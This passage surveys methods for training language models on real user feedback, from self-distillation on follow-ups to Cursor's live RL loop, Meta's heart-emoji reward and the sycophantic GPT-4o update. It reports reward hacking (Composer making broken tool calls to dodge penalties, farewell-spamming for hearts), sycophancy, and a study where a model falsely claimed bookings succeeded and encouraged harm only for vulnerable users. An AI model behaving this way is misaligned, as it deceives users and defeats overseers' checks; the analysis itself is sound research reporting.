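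The first method has Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rewrite its own answer in response to the user's follow-up. The rewrite and the original form a preference pair for DPO, unless a reward model scores the rewrite lower. The second method works for requests without a follow-up. The policy writes 64 responses, a reward model with the persona in its prompt scores them, and the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses form a pair.

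The second method reached a length-adjusted win rate of 77.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0, higher than any of their baselines, including training on the same prompts without personas. This is a strong result for an 8-billion-parameter model, but because the judgements come from the reward model, it is weak evidence of how much the users' complaints contributed. Jin and colleagues also report that filtering for quality was essential.

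The first method uses conversations from WildChat, whose users were talking to ChatGPT. The team didn't want to train Llama on another company's outputs, so they kept the users' messages and had Llama write new answers to go between them. The drawback is that a complaint about a mistake in ChatGPT's answer may now follow a Llama answer without that mistake.

No public logs of real users were available for reasoning tasks, so Jin and colleagues simulated users who read a wrong solution to a maths problem and pointed out the faulty step without correcting it. Training on rewrites of 10,000 such solutions raised average accuracy on four benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%. However, human annotators had already marked the faulty steps, so this feedback still required annotation work.

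### Rescoring the old answer

Kleine Buening and colleagues use the content of a follow-up without generating a new answer. They rely on the fact that a language model often knows how to improve an answer once it has the user's reply in its prompt. Their method, called self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), has four steps:

1. The policy answers a request, and the user replies.
2. The same policy calculates how probable each token of its answer was, given the conversation up to that point.
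3. It calculates the probabilities again with the user's reply added to the prompt, labelled as a future message to use as guidance.
4. Training makes a token more probable if its probability went up in step 3, and less probable if it went down.

The strength of the push on each token is

signal = ln(probability with the reply / probability without it)

In the paper's example, a user asks whether water is wet and asks for only YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet." and the user objects, "I said YES or NO only." The probabilities below are invented to show how the signal works.

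| Token | Without the reply | With the reply | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.90 | 0.95 | +0.05 |
| , | 0.60 | 0.05 | −2.48 |
| water | 0.80 | 0.70 | −0.13 |
| is | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| wet | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |

The method assigns nearly all the blame to the comma, where the answer should have stopped. The later words get little blame because each token's probability is conditioned on the tokens before it, and "wet" is likely after "YES, water is" whatever the user wants. Wu and colleagues needed workers to mark faulty passages to get feedback this precise, but this method needs only one complaint about the whole answer, provided the model understands it.

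When a user asked for a more formal version of an email, words such as "Hey" and "Quick" got large negative signals. The signals were close to zero throughout when the user instead changed the subject and asked for 27 × 4. The developer therefore doesn't have to detect which follow-ups contain feedback.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also argue that the method indirectly maximises what the user wants. Under idealised assumptions about users and models, the signal added up over a whole answer equals, on average, the user's reward for that answer minus ln Z. In the derivation of DPO, Z was the same for every response to a prompt and cancelled out, but here it depends on the response. If a user likes one answer a point more than another, regardless of what they type next, ln Z is also a point higher and the signal is the same for both. Satisfaction that doesn't affect the user's next message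 therefore doesn't affect the signal, so the argument is good intuition but doesn't guarantee that the method maximises what the user wants.

### Results from 14,000 conversations

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models using around 50,000 replies from the roughly 14,000 conversations in *WildFeedback* that contain a follow-up. The table gives scores before and after training. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that software can check, such as a word limit, and MMLU-Pro tests knowledge.

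| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | Arena-Hard, maths and code | Arena-Hard, creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Olmo3-7B (SFT) | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo3-7B (DPO) | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

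Most of the gains are small. The only large one was 8.2 points on AlpacaEval, for Qwen3-4B, the model on which the team had tuned the learning rate. That model also had the only real decline, from 9.0 to 7.8 on maths and code. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that the method works best when a model can reliably interpret the reply, and that the signal is weaker or less stable in smaller models.

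The logged answers came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the data were off-policy, meaning each model was learning from complaints about answers it might never have given. Training a model to copy old chat logs can make it worse. When the team trained Qwen3-4B to imitate the logged answers, its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9, presumably because some of the answers were worse than its own.

They also trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 random WildChat conversations, without selecting for feedback. AlpacaEval rose slightly, from 49.3 to 50.7, compared with 51.9 when the conversations were selected for feedback. The maths and code score fell slightly, from 14.0 to 13.4.

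The personalization gains are much larger. A simulated user preferred short, casual summaries that a beginner could follow, and commented after each one. Qwen3-4B beat its original version 85% of the time after 50 interactions, and over 95% of the time after 200. When the team reversed the user's preferences after 250 interactions, the model reversed its style as well. In another test, Qwen3-8B learned three compatible preferences in turn, with 500 interactions each, and kept the earlier ones.

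These users were ideal teachers because a language model played each one, with instructions to comment briefly and only on the preferences in its profile. A model with the same profile then judged the results. The trained model did about as well as, and sometimes better than, an untrained one with the profile in its prompt. If a user can say what they want, putting it in the prompt is far simpler than changing the weights.

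### Deciding what should become a habit

A request to make an email more formal may mean that the first draft was wrong, or only that this user wanted this email to be formal. SDPO penalises "Hey" in both cases. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, propose a method called SLIFT that tries to tell the two apart. It has the model split each message into separate points and put each one into one of three groups:

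- Fix: something that every good answer to the original request needs, such as a correct fact or a length the user had specified.
- Spec: a compatible extra that a good answer could do without, such as an analogy from cooking.
- Null: anything that gives no reliable direction, such as an unrelated request for a poem.

Two small sets of added weights learn from these conversations. The first learns the fixes through a version of self-distillation, which makes them part of the model's default behaviour. The second learns to judge whether an extra would suit a finished answer. If so, it writes a short instruction and the model revises the answer. Training excludes the nulls.

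Li and colleagues used 15,000 examples from WildFB, a dataset of real feedback drawn from WildChat. With Qwen3-8B, 19% of the points were fixes, 43% were extras and 38% were nulls. If a developer treats every follow-up as a correction, about four-fifths of what the model learns may therefore be wrong when applied generally.

A larger model, Ministral3-14B, gained 1.4 points on IFEval and 0.5 on AlpacaEval from learning only the fixes. Adding the second set of weights raised the scores by another 2.4 and 2.1. Most of the gain therefore came from an extra check on each answer, which takes more computation every time someone uses the model. Using the same weights for both fixes and extras gave smaller gains. The worst variant trained the second set of weights without any examples of answers to leave alone, and its IFEval score dropped from 69.7 to 57.6.

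The same paper shows that simulated users are much easier to learn from than real ones. Li and colleagues had a language model check whether feedback was relevant, specific, informative about the problem and possible to act on. Simulated users gave fully usable feedback on 97.0% of tasks, and real users on 50.4%. The gap barely changed when the two sets were matched by type of task. Personalization that takes 50 interactions with a simulated user would probably take considerably more with a real one.

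### Users who say thank you for a failure

Real users are also polite. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) tested what happens when a small model learns from its users every night. It is a single-author preprint that the author's company funded, and all the users were simulated, but few other studies follow this kind of training for so long.

There were 127 runs, lasting up to a year. In most of them, Qwen3-0.6B worked as a shopping assistant in a simulated online store, with 30 new tasks a day. Each night, it trained on the attempts that a judge had accepted as successful. When the judge knew the true outcome, the model's score on held-out tasks rose from about 13 out of 100 to 62 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own attempts, its score reached 55 in a week but fell to 27 by the end of the second week.

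Kongsilp then trained a separate model to judge from the user's reactions which attempts had succeeded. It worked fairly well with users who spoke plainly. With more realistic users, performance fell to almost zero in three of five runs after the first night. In each of those runs, the model had accepted as successes between one and three attempts in which the assistant bought nothing and the user politely gave up. One such user had written, "That's perfectly fine, thank you so much for trying to help me!"

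A new version of the judge first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict on the result. It mistook 1.0% of polite complaints and give-ups for success, down from 15.8%. Four of five runs then stayed near the best possible score for two weeks. But clear verdicts were rare, so the model had only about two lessons a day. By day 60, the scores of those four runs had fallen to between 9 and 22. Kongsilp couldn't explain the decline, since nearly all the lessons were correct.

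Across 97 two-week runs, those with a larger share of failures among their lessons tended to have worse final scores. The Spearman correlation, which compares rankings on a scale from −1 to 1, was −0.81. Kongsilp acknowledges that this is partly circular, because a model that has collapsed produces only failures to learn from. Leaving out the runs with a perfect judge weakens the correlation to −0.61. The first night provides better evidence because all the runs started at about the same level. Of the 20 runs that learned from user reactions, seven trained on a failure that night, and six of those ended at 3 or below. Only one of the other 13 ended below 28, and it had never learned anything.

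The last experiment used customer service tasks, in which the agent changes bookings and orders in a database that the customer can't see. The judge read the customers' thanks correctly, but 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures. If an agent fails four tasks out of five and customers can't tell which ones failed, four out of five thank-yous will follow a failure, even if the customers aren't especially polite.

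In these runs, the share of test tasks that the 1.7-billion-parameter model completed fell from 23% to 4%. It also fell to 13% with a judge that knew the true outcomes, so inaccurate judgments explained only part of the drop. The models were tiny, and in the shop they mostly learned to complete a purchase, so a larger model might not collapse so easily. Reading the messages better still wouldn't recover information that the customer never had. People who ask for medical advice or a summary of a contract they haven't read are in much the same position.

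### Mouse movements and gaze

Even users who type nothing may show what they think of an answer by how they read it. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded the mouse movements and gaze of 59 crowdworkers over 1,336 interactions. The workers chose topics, asked language models about them and rated the answers. Software used their webcams to estimate where on the screen they were looking.

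The team used these recordings to predict which of two answers a worker preferred. Reward models given only the text were right about 55% of the time, barely better than guessing, because all the answers came from good models. Adding mouse and gaze data raised accuracy to 64%. However, the team had picked the 50 most useful measurements using all the data, including the answers they later tested on, and without that selection accuracy was 61%. The most useful measurements were how long people spent on an answer and how far they read.

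Chang and colleagues then used the predictions to train eight small models with a form of DPO. An AI judge scored answers from 1 to 10. Predictions from text alone raised the average score by 0.12, and predictions that also used mouse movements raised it by 0.35. Adding gaze reduced the gain to 0.19, even though it made the predictions slightly more accurate. Mouse movements work best for long answers, because people have to move the mouse to scroll through them.

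This is convenient for developers, since a website can record mouse activity without a camera. But the workers knew about the recording, and the site required them to spend at least 90 seconds on each conversation. Someone at home may scroll to the end of an answer because they like it, or because they are still looking for the part they need.

### The costs that replace raters' pay

Developers who learn from chat logs spend less on labeling but more on filtering and computing. They also lose control over who gives the feedback. About two-thirds of LMSYS conversations have no follow-up, so a user who gets a bad answer and leaves contributes no feedback, while one who argues for twenty turns may contribute a dozen complaints. Jin and colleagues kept only users with enough history and meaningful feedback, which gives frequent users even more influence.

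The public datasets have further biases. LMSYS came from a site where people compare models, and WildChat from people who accepted free access to ChatGPT in exchange for sharing their conversations. In a sample of 5,000 WildChat users, Jin and colleagues found that 85% preferred a serious tone and 5% a casual one. A model trained on their complaints would learn to be formal, which might not suit people who want a different tone.

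Some users will also try to steer the model on purpose. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that their method can't distinguish honest feedback from an attempt to weaken safety rules through repeated replies. Users are harder to deter from this than paid raters, who would lose their jobs, because a user can open another account.

Loss of privacy is the hardest drawback to quantify. Liu and colleagues warn that models trained on conversations may leak private information, and Kleine Buening and colleagues call for transparency, consent and rules about how developers use the data. WildChat's users at least accepted a clear exchange, but a user who pastes in a colleague's email and asks for a politer reply can't consent on the colleague's behalf. Consent is also difficult to withdraw, because deleting a conversation doesn't undo the changes that training on it has already made to a model's weights.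 Chang and colleagues had their workers' consent, but they worry that results like theirs will encourage companies to track people who haven't given it.

Training on the user's device, as Kongsilp proposes, would keep the conversations private. But each model would then have only one person's feedback, and two clear verdicts a day were too few for a model to keep even a simple skill. Asking permission first is fairer than collecting everything, but people with a medical or legal problem have the most reason to refuse. The model would then get the least feedback on conversations where a bad answer can do serious harm.

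## Training a product on its users' behaviour

Most training on chat logs uses old conversations, often with another company's model. A company with a popular product can instead release a new version of its own model, record how users respond, train on those responses and release the next version the same day. The feedback is then always about the current model, and nobody has to wait for raters. But mistakes also reach users the same day. If the company misreads what users' behaviour means, the next version will get better at producing that behaviour without becoming more helpful.

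### One cycle, from use to release

In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described how the company Cursor trains Composer, the model in its code editor that reads files, runs commands and edits code on a programmer's instructions. Each cycle has five steps:

1. Programmers work with the current version, and the editor records how they respond to what it does.
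2. Software converts the responses into rewards. One cycle draws on billions of tokens of use.
3. Training adjusts the model's weights to make well-rewarded actions more probable.
4. The team runs the new version through a set of tests, including the company's own CursorBench, to check that nothing has become significantly worse.
5. If the results are good, the new version replaces the old one, and the editor starts recording responses to it.

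The whole cycle takes about five hours. Training on live use avoids two problems with the simulated environments in which developers usually train coding models. Jackson and colleagues say that the computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. In an interview for Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, the Cursor researcher Federico Cassano says that a model can sometimes tell a fake environment from a real one, and that it behaves differently in training than in production.

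The speed keeps the data on-policy. Jain (2025) explains in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that Cursor's updates are reliable only if the recorded actions came from the policy being updated. The company therefore has to deploy the new version after each update to get fresh samples.

Fresh data also helps when models are updated much less often. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe 15 successive versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In one test, they trained the same starting model on prompts from users' conversations with either the latest version or earlier ones. When the model was trained on the latest prompts, users engaged about 1.6% more often, and those who engaged at all did so 10.6% more. Preference labels also became outdated quickly. A reward model trained on comparisons up to September 2024 was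 right 73% of the time on that month's batch, but only 56% to 58% on batches from the next three months.

A short cycle helps little if the responses are mostly noise. Someone may reject a good suggestion because they have changed their mind about the whole function. Suppose users accept 30% of one version's suggestions and would accept 31% of the next version's. With 1,000 suggestions from each version, chance typically shifts the measured difference by about 2 points, which hides the improvement. With 100,000 from each, chance shifts it by about 0.2 points. The error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so detecting an effect half as large takes four times as much data. Training updates average over noisy responses in the same way, and Jackson and colleagues say they need large batches to see any progress. Only a product with a great many users can collect large batches in short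 cycles.

### When to suggest nothing

Cursor first used this approach on Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next change and suggests it. The programmer accepts the suggestion by pressing the Tab key. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. In 2025, Cursor took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next update, and at that daily rate Tab handles 25 to 33 million requests in that time.

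Bad suggestions distract people, so the model has to learn when to stay out of the way. Jain gives a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one that the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25%. More generally, if an accepted suggestion earns a and a rejected one costs b, showing it pays when

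p > b / (a + b)

A company can therefore set the threshold by choosing the two rewards. With rewards of 0.5 and −0.5, for example, the model would learn to show only suggestions that are more likely than not to be accepted. The real reward also depends on a suggestion's length and on possible jumps to other places in the code.

An alternative is to filter the model's output without changing the model. Jain cites a 2022 analysis of GitHub Copilot, a rival product, which found that Copilot used a small separate model to score each situation on 11 features and blocked suggestions when the score was below 15%. Cursor wanted the model that makes the suggestions to learn the threshold, because it already has a detailed representation of the code.

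The resulting version of Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is 1.01, users accepted about as many suggestions as before for the same amount of use. If they had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions from the old model, they would accept about 30 of the new model's 79 in the same situations, and rejections would fall from 70 to 49. The improvement came from removing bad suggestions, which helps users concentrate, but there is no sign that the model offered more good ones.

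Composer's results are smaller. Jackson and colleagues tested new versions of Composer 1.5 in A/B tests, which compare a new version with the old one by giving each to different users. Edits that stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response delays fell by 10.3%. The shorter delays could explain some of the drop in complaints. These figures, like those for Tab, are Cursor's own, published without the underlying rates or margins of error. In August 2026, when its current model was Composer 2.5, Cursor still described training on real interactions and releasing improved versions several times a day.

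### Training on heart emojis

Chatbot users rarely give a signal as clear as a programmer accepting a line of code. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart emoji that people can add to a reply from Meta's chatbot by pressing and holding it. They wanted a signal that was plentiful, clearly positive and related to long-term satisfaction. Only about one in 1,000 replies gets a heart, but Meta's chatbot has enough traffic for this to produce a large number of them.

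The link to long-term satisfaction is based on whether new users were still active in their second week. Users who hearted a 10-percentage-point higher share of replies on their first day had 8% higher odds of staying, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. This is only a correlation, and 10 points is a very large difference when users heart one in 1,000 replies.

The team trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a million replies to predict the chance that a reply would receive a heart. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts each version produced in live tests. However, the team had not trained any of those versions to earn hearts, so this doesn't show that the predictions would remain accurate for a policy trained to raise the predicted score.

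They then used the predictor as one of three rewards for a 70-billion-parameter policy. The other two came from reward models trained on paid annotators' judgements of helpfulness and safety, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. Each reward had its own set of prompts. They trained three versions that differed only in the weight on hearts, and tested each on at least a million live prompts.

| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
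|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations, % | 11.4 | 12.8 | 12.7 |
| Replies containing "bye", % | 0.72 | 2.0 | 2.8 |

Even with a million prompts per version, the 95% confidence interval for the smaller gain runs from 0.7% to 18.7%. The true interval is probably wider, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, but one user can leave several hearts. The larger gain is much more certain, with an interval of 19% to 37%.

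Replies became more cheerful, and the biggest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. People often leave a heart when a conversation ends, so the policy also learned to end conversations. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. In one example, a user says hello and the chatbot replies that it was nice chatting and wishes them a wonderful day. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who was typing gibberish.

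For every 100,000 replies, that version received 28 more hearts and used "bye" in about 2,100 more of them. In the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get a heart. If that ratio held in the live test, the extra goodbyes would explain only about two of the 28 extra hearts. Most of the gain must then have come from the general change in tone, of which the goodbyes were the easiest symptom to count.

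The extra 28 hearts per 100,000 replies probably didn't make anyone much happier with the product. Even if hearts caused people to stay, the study's estimate implies this increase would raise the odds of staying by about 0.02%. Meanwhile, the helpfulness score fell by 16%. The heart predictor was also poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones. Han and colleagues favour the version with the lower weight, which lost 4% on helpfulness and showed no obvious repetition.

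### Gaps between the reward and the work

Programmers who use Cursor care about working code, which should be harder to fake than a warm tone, but Composer still learned ways to avoid bad scores. Composer acts by calling tools, for example to read a file. The team originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so a broken call could never earn a negative reward. Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Suppose success earns 1 and failure earns −1. A task with a 30% chance of success has an average reward of −0.4, so a broken call is better because it counts as 0. Jackson and colleagues fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

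In a harder case, Composer learned to ask a clarifying question whenever an edit looked risky. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Programmers want questions when a request is ambiguous, but the reward gave Composer no reason to stop asking, and the share of responses with edits began to fall steeply. The team noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward. Tab also gets zero reward for doing nothing, which is sensible because the programmer can carry on typing, whereas a programmer who asks Composer to fix a bug still has the bug if it makes no edit.

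Acceptance rate, the measure that Tab improved, also has a weakness. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that the original Copilot aimed for the highest acceptance rate possible, which could favour a large number of short, simple suggestions. For example, a suggestion that finishes a five-letter word might have a 60% chance of acceptance, and one that writes a 200-character function might have a 25% chance. The word has the higher acceptance rate, but it saves three characters of typing on average, while the function saves 50. Under Jain's simplified reward, the function would earn exactly zero on average, which is presumably one reason the real reward takes length into account.

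GitHub now also measures how many characters users accept and keep, since people often accept a suggestion and then delete it. By the company's own account, its newer model raised this figure by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%. This measure can also be gamed by making suggestions longer. An early version of the new model learned to pad its code with unnecessary comments until the team added a penalty for them.

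Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is easier to catch in a live product, because real users trying to get things done won't put up with it. They say that each attempt becomes a bug report, and that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it must produce a better model. Their two cases support the claim that hacking is easier to catch, at least when the damage is visible, as when a programmer notices that no edit has arrived. The claim about better models depends on its condition, and people can want something that is bad for them or be pleased with work they can't check.

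### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known failure of this kind was an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update made the model flatter people, encourage their anger and doubts, and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI began releasing it on 24 April, and it reached all users the next day. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong and changed the model's system prompt. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

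The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thinks the user ratings probably added to the problem, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. The company presents this as an early assessment and didn't publish a test isolating the effect of the ratings.

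Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation. They report that teams examining the update found it had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

In A/B tests, users preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI's automated tests of behaviour also generally looked good, though none of those required for release measured sycophancy. But some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought that it was too eager to validate users and keep them talking. OpenAI released it anyway, and has since called this the wrong decision.

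An A/B test is a poor safeguard here because it largely repeats the measurement used in training, so a policy trained to earn approval will earn more approval in the test. The problem became obvious only when users compared replies in public, such as one saying that a café selling soggy cereal had potential. A single flattering reply is pleasant, and users need to see a few before they notice that the model praises everything.

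Daily return rates don't solve this either. In a study that OpenAI ran with MIT in 2024, people who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Unhappy people may use it more, so the study doesn't show that heavy use harmed them, but it is a good reason not to treat frequent use as evidence of benefit. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. The April update was live for only a few days and probably accounts for few of these cases. However, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also called the version that the company restored too sycophantic.

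Training on users' choices can also make a model more appealing to users without making it more capable. *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, by ziyunli, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI trained GPT-4o on head-to-head choices that ChatGPT offered users millions of times a day. Early versions trained heavily on these choices reportedly improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning.

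### Different answers for vulnerable users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether a policy could learn to mislead only the people who reward it for doing so, which would be harder to notice than sycophancy towards everyone. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in repeated rounds, using KTO on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The four settings were therapy-like conversations, booking tickets, advice about risky choices and questions about politics.

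The safety-trained model behaved well in nearly all cases at first, but within a few rounds it was encouraging drug use for simulated users who wanted approval for it. In the booking setting, where the booking tool always failed and the user couldn't see this, the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. This is a worse form of the problem of users politely thanking a model for failed work, because here the model learns to cause the misunderstanding.

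The team then made only 2% of the therapy users vulnerable, meaning that they approved of harmful encouragement, while the rest approved of sound advice. The model learned to recognise the 2% from details about them in the conversation and gave harmful answers only to them. In the simplest case, a model that always gives sound advice gets approval from 98% of users and one that gives harmful advice only to the vulnerable gets 100%, so the second model would win an A/B test.

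Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little or no change, even when all the simulated users had been vulnerable. When only 2% had been, the results were no different from the original model's. In the therapy setting, adding ordinary safety data improved the safety scores but did little to stop the harmful behaviour, even when it made up three-quarters of the training data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the model from lying about success, but the model then learned to talk users out of travelling, which is harder to detect.

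The researchers simulated these users and designed them to reward bad behaviour, and they acknowledge that the advice setting in particular is unrealistic. The experiment therefore shows what training will do if such users exist and the model can identify them, but not how many there are. Even very small groups could matter, because the model's targeting of vulnerable users showed little sign of weakening as their share shrank. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of ChatGPT users, about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

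### Later outcomes as a check

One remedy is to wait to see how much of the model's text stays in the file, which is better evidence of quality than a press of the Tab key. GitHub and Cursor both track something of this kind. But waiting conflicts with the short cycle. If Cursor waited a day to see whether an edit survived, it would release about five newer versions of Composer in the meantime, and the data would be off-policy. Jackson and colleagues expect this tension to grow as models work alone for hours on longer tasks. Feedback will come less often, but each piece should be clearer because the user is judging a finished result.

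A company can avoid the conflict by training on quick signals and using slower ones to decide whether to release a version. That works for code, where survival is some evidence of quality. For conversation, the obvious slow signal is whether people come back, and the sycophantic GPT-4o did well on that. Han and colleagues add that retention is much harder to predict from individual replies than hearts are. Asking people a month later whether the advice worked would be more informative, but none of these companies reports doing it.

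### Several rewards instead of one

Meta and OpenAI both used several rewards at once so that no single signal would dominate. The heart experiment suggests that this limits the damage but doesn't prevent it, since helpfulness still fell with every increase in the weight on hearts. Han and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, rewarding hearts only for replies that already score well on helpfulness, which would stop a policy from trading helpfulness for hearts.

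Nie and colleagues were more cautious with user signals. They found that people tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where farewells and flattery are common, and often don't give one when the model asks a useful question. Models trained to predict these reactions therefore favoured long answers over questions, much as the heart predictor had. The team still based the main reward for reinforcement learning on trained annotators' comparisons, and used predicted user reactions only to help choose examples for the policy to imitate.

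Seven of the eight versions that Nie and colleagues released to the public raised engagement in week-long A/B tests, so paid judgements and live traffic seem to work well together. But their goal was to increase engagement, and they didn't measure whether chatting more made people better off.

A policy can also pick up habits that the reward doesn't encourage. When the team removed all emojis from the text that the reward model scored, the policy's average still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 emojis per reply over 120 training steps, because the policy was copying the style of earlier turns in its training conversations. In a live loop, an earlier version of the same model wrote those turns, so a habit can grow from one release to the next. The team now cleans the conversations as well as the rewards.

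### Tests before release

The twelfth version, the exception among Meta's eight, shows how a check can help detect overfitting. A reward model trained on users' conversations rated it above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, compared with the usual 50% to 65%. Another reward model, trained on conversations with the company's own testers, did so only 43.7% of the time. In the live test, engagement per active user fell by 2.9% and emoji use rose sharply. Nie and colleagues now treat a large gap between the two reward models, or a win rate above 65%, as a sign of overfitting. The limit is sensible, although it is based on a single failure. The next three versions stayed within it, and engagement rose again.

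Releasing a new version to a few users first limits the harm from problems that show up quickly. Meta typically gives a new version 10% of its traffic for a week. OpenAI also ran a small test before its April release, but the test made the company more confident in a bad model. The choice of measurements therefore matters more than the size of the test group. OpenAI later promised to add tests for sycophancy, let concerns about behaviour block a release even when A/B results look good, and let volunteers try some versions early.

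Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the non-profit Common Sense Media, found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 after making it less validating, and some users complained that they had lost a friend. In October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

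Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI took account of some users' preference for GPT-4o's warmth when it developed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that people can now set how warm and enthusiastic the chatbot is. OpenAI had already argued in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that one default can't suit 500 million weekly users. A setting is a more reliable signal than a thumbs-up because the user chooses a tone deliberately, and the choice doesn't change the model for everyone else. But it doesn't protect someone who chooses the friendliest setting and then asks whether to stop taking their medication.
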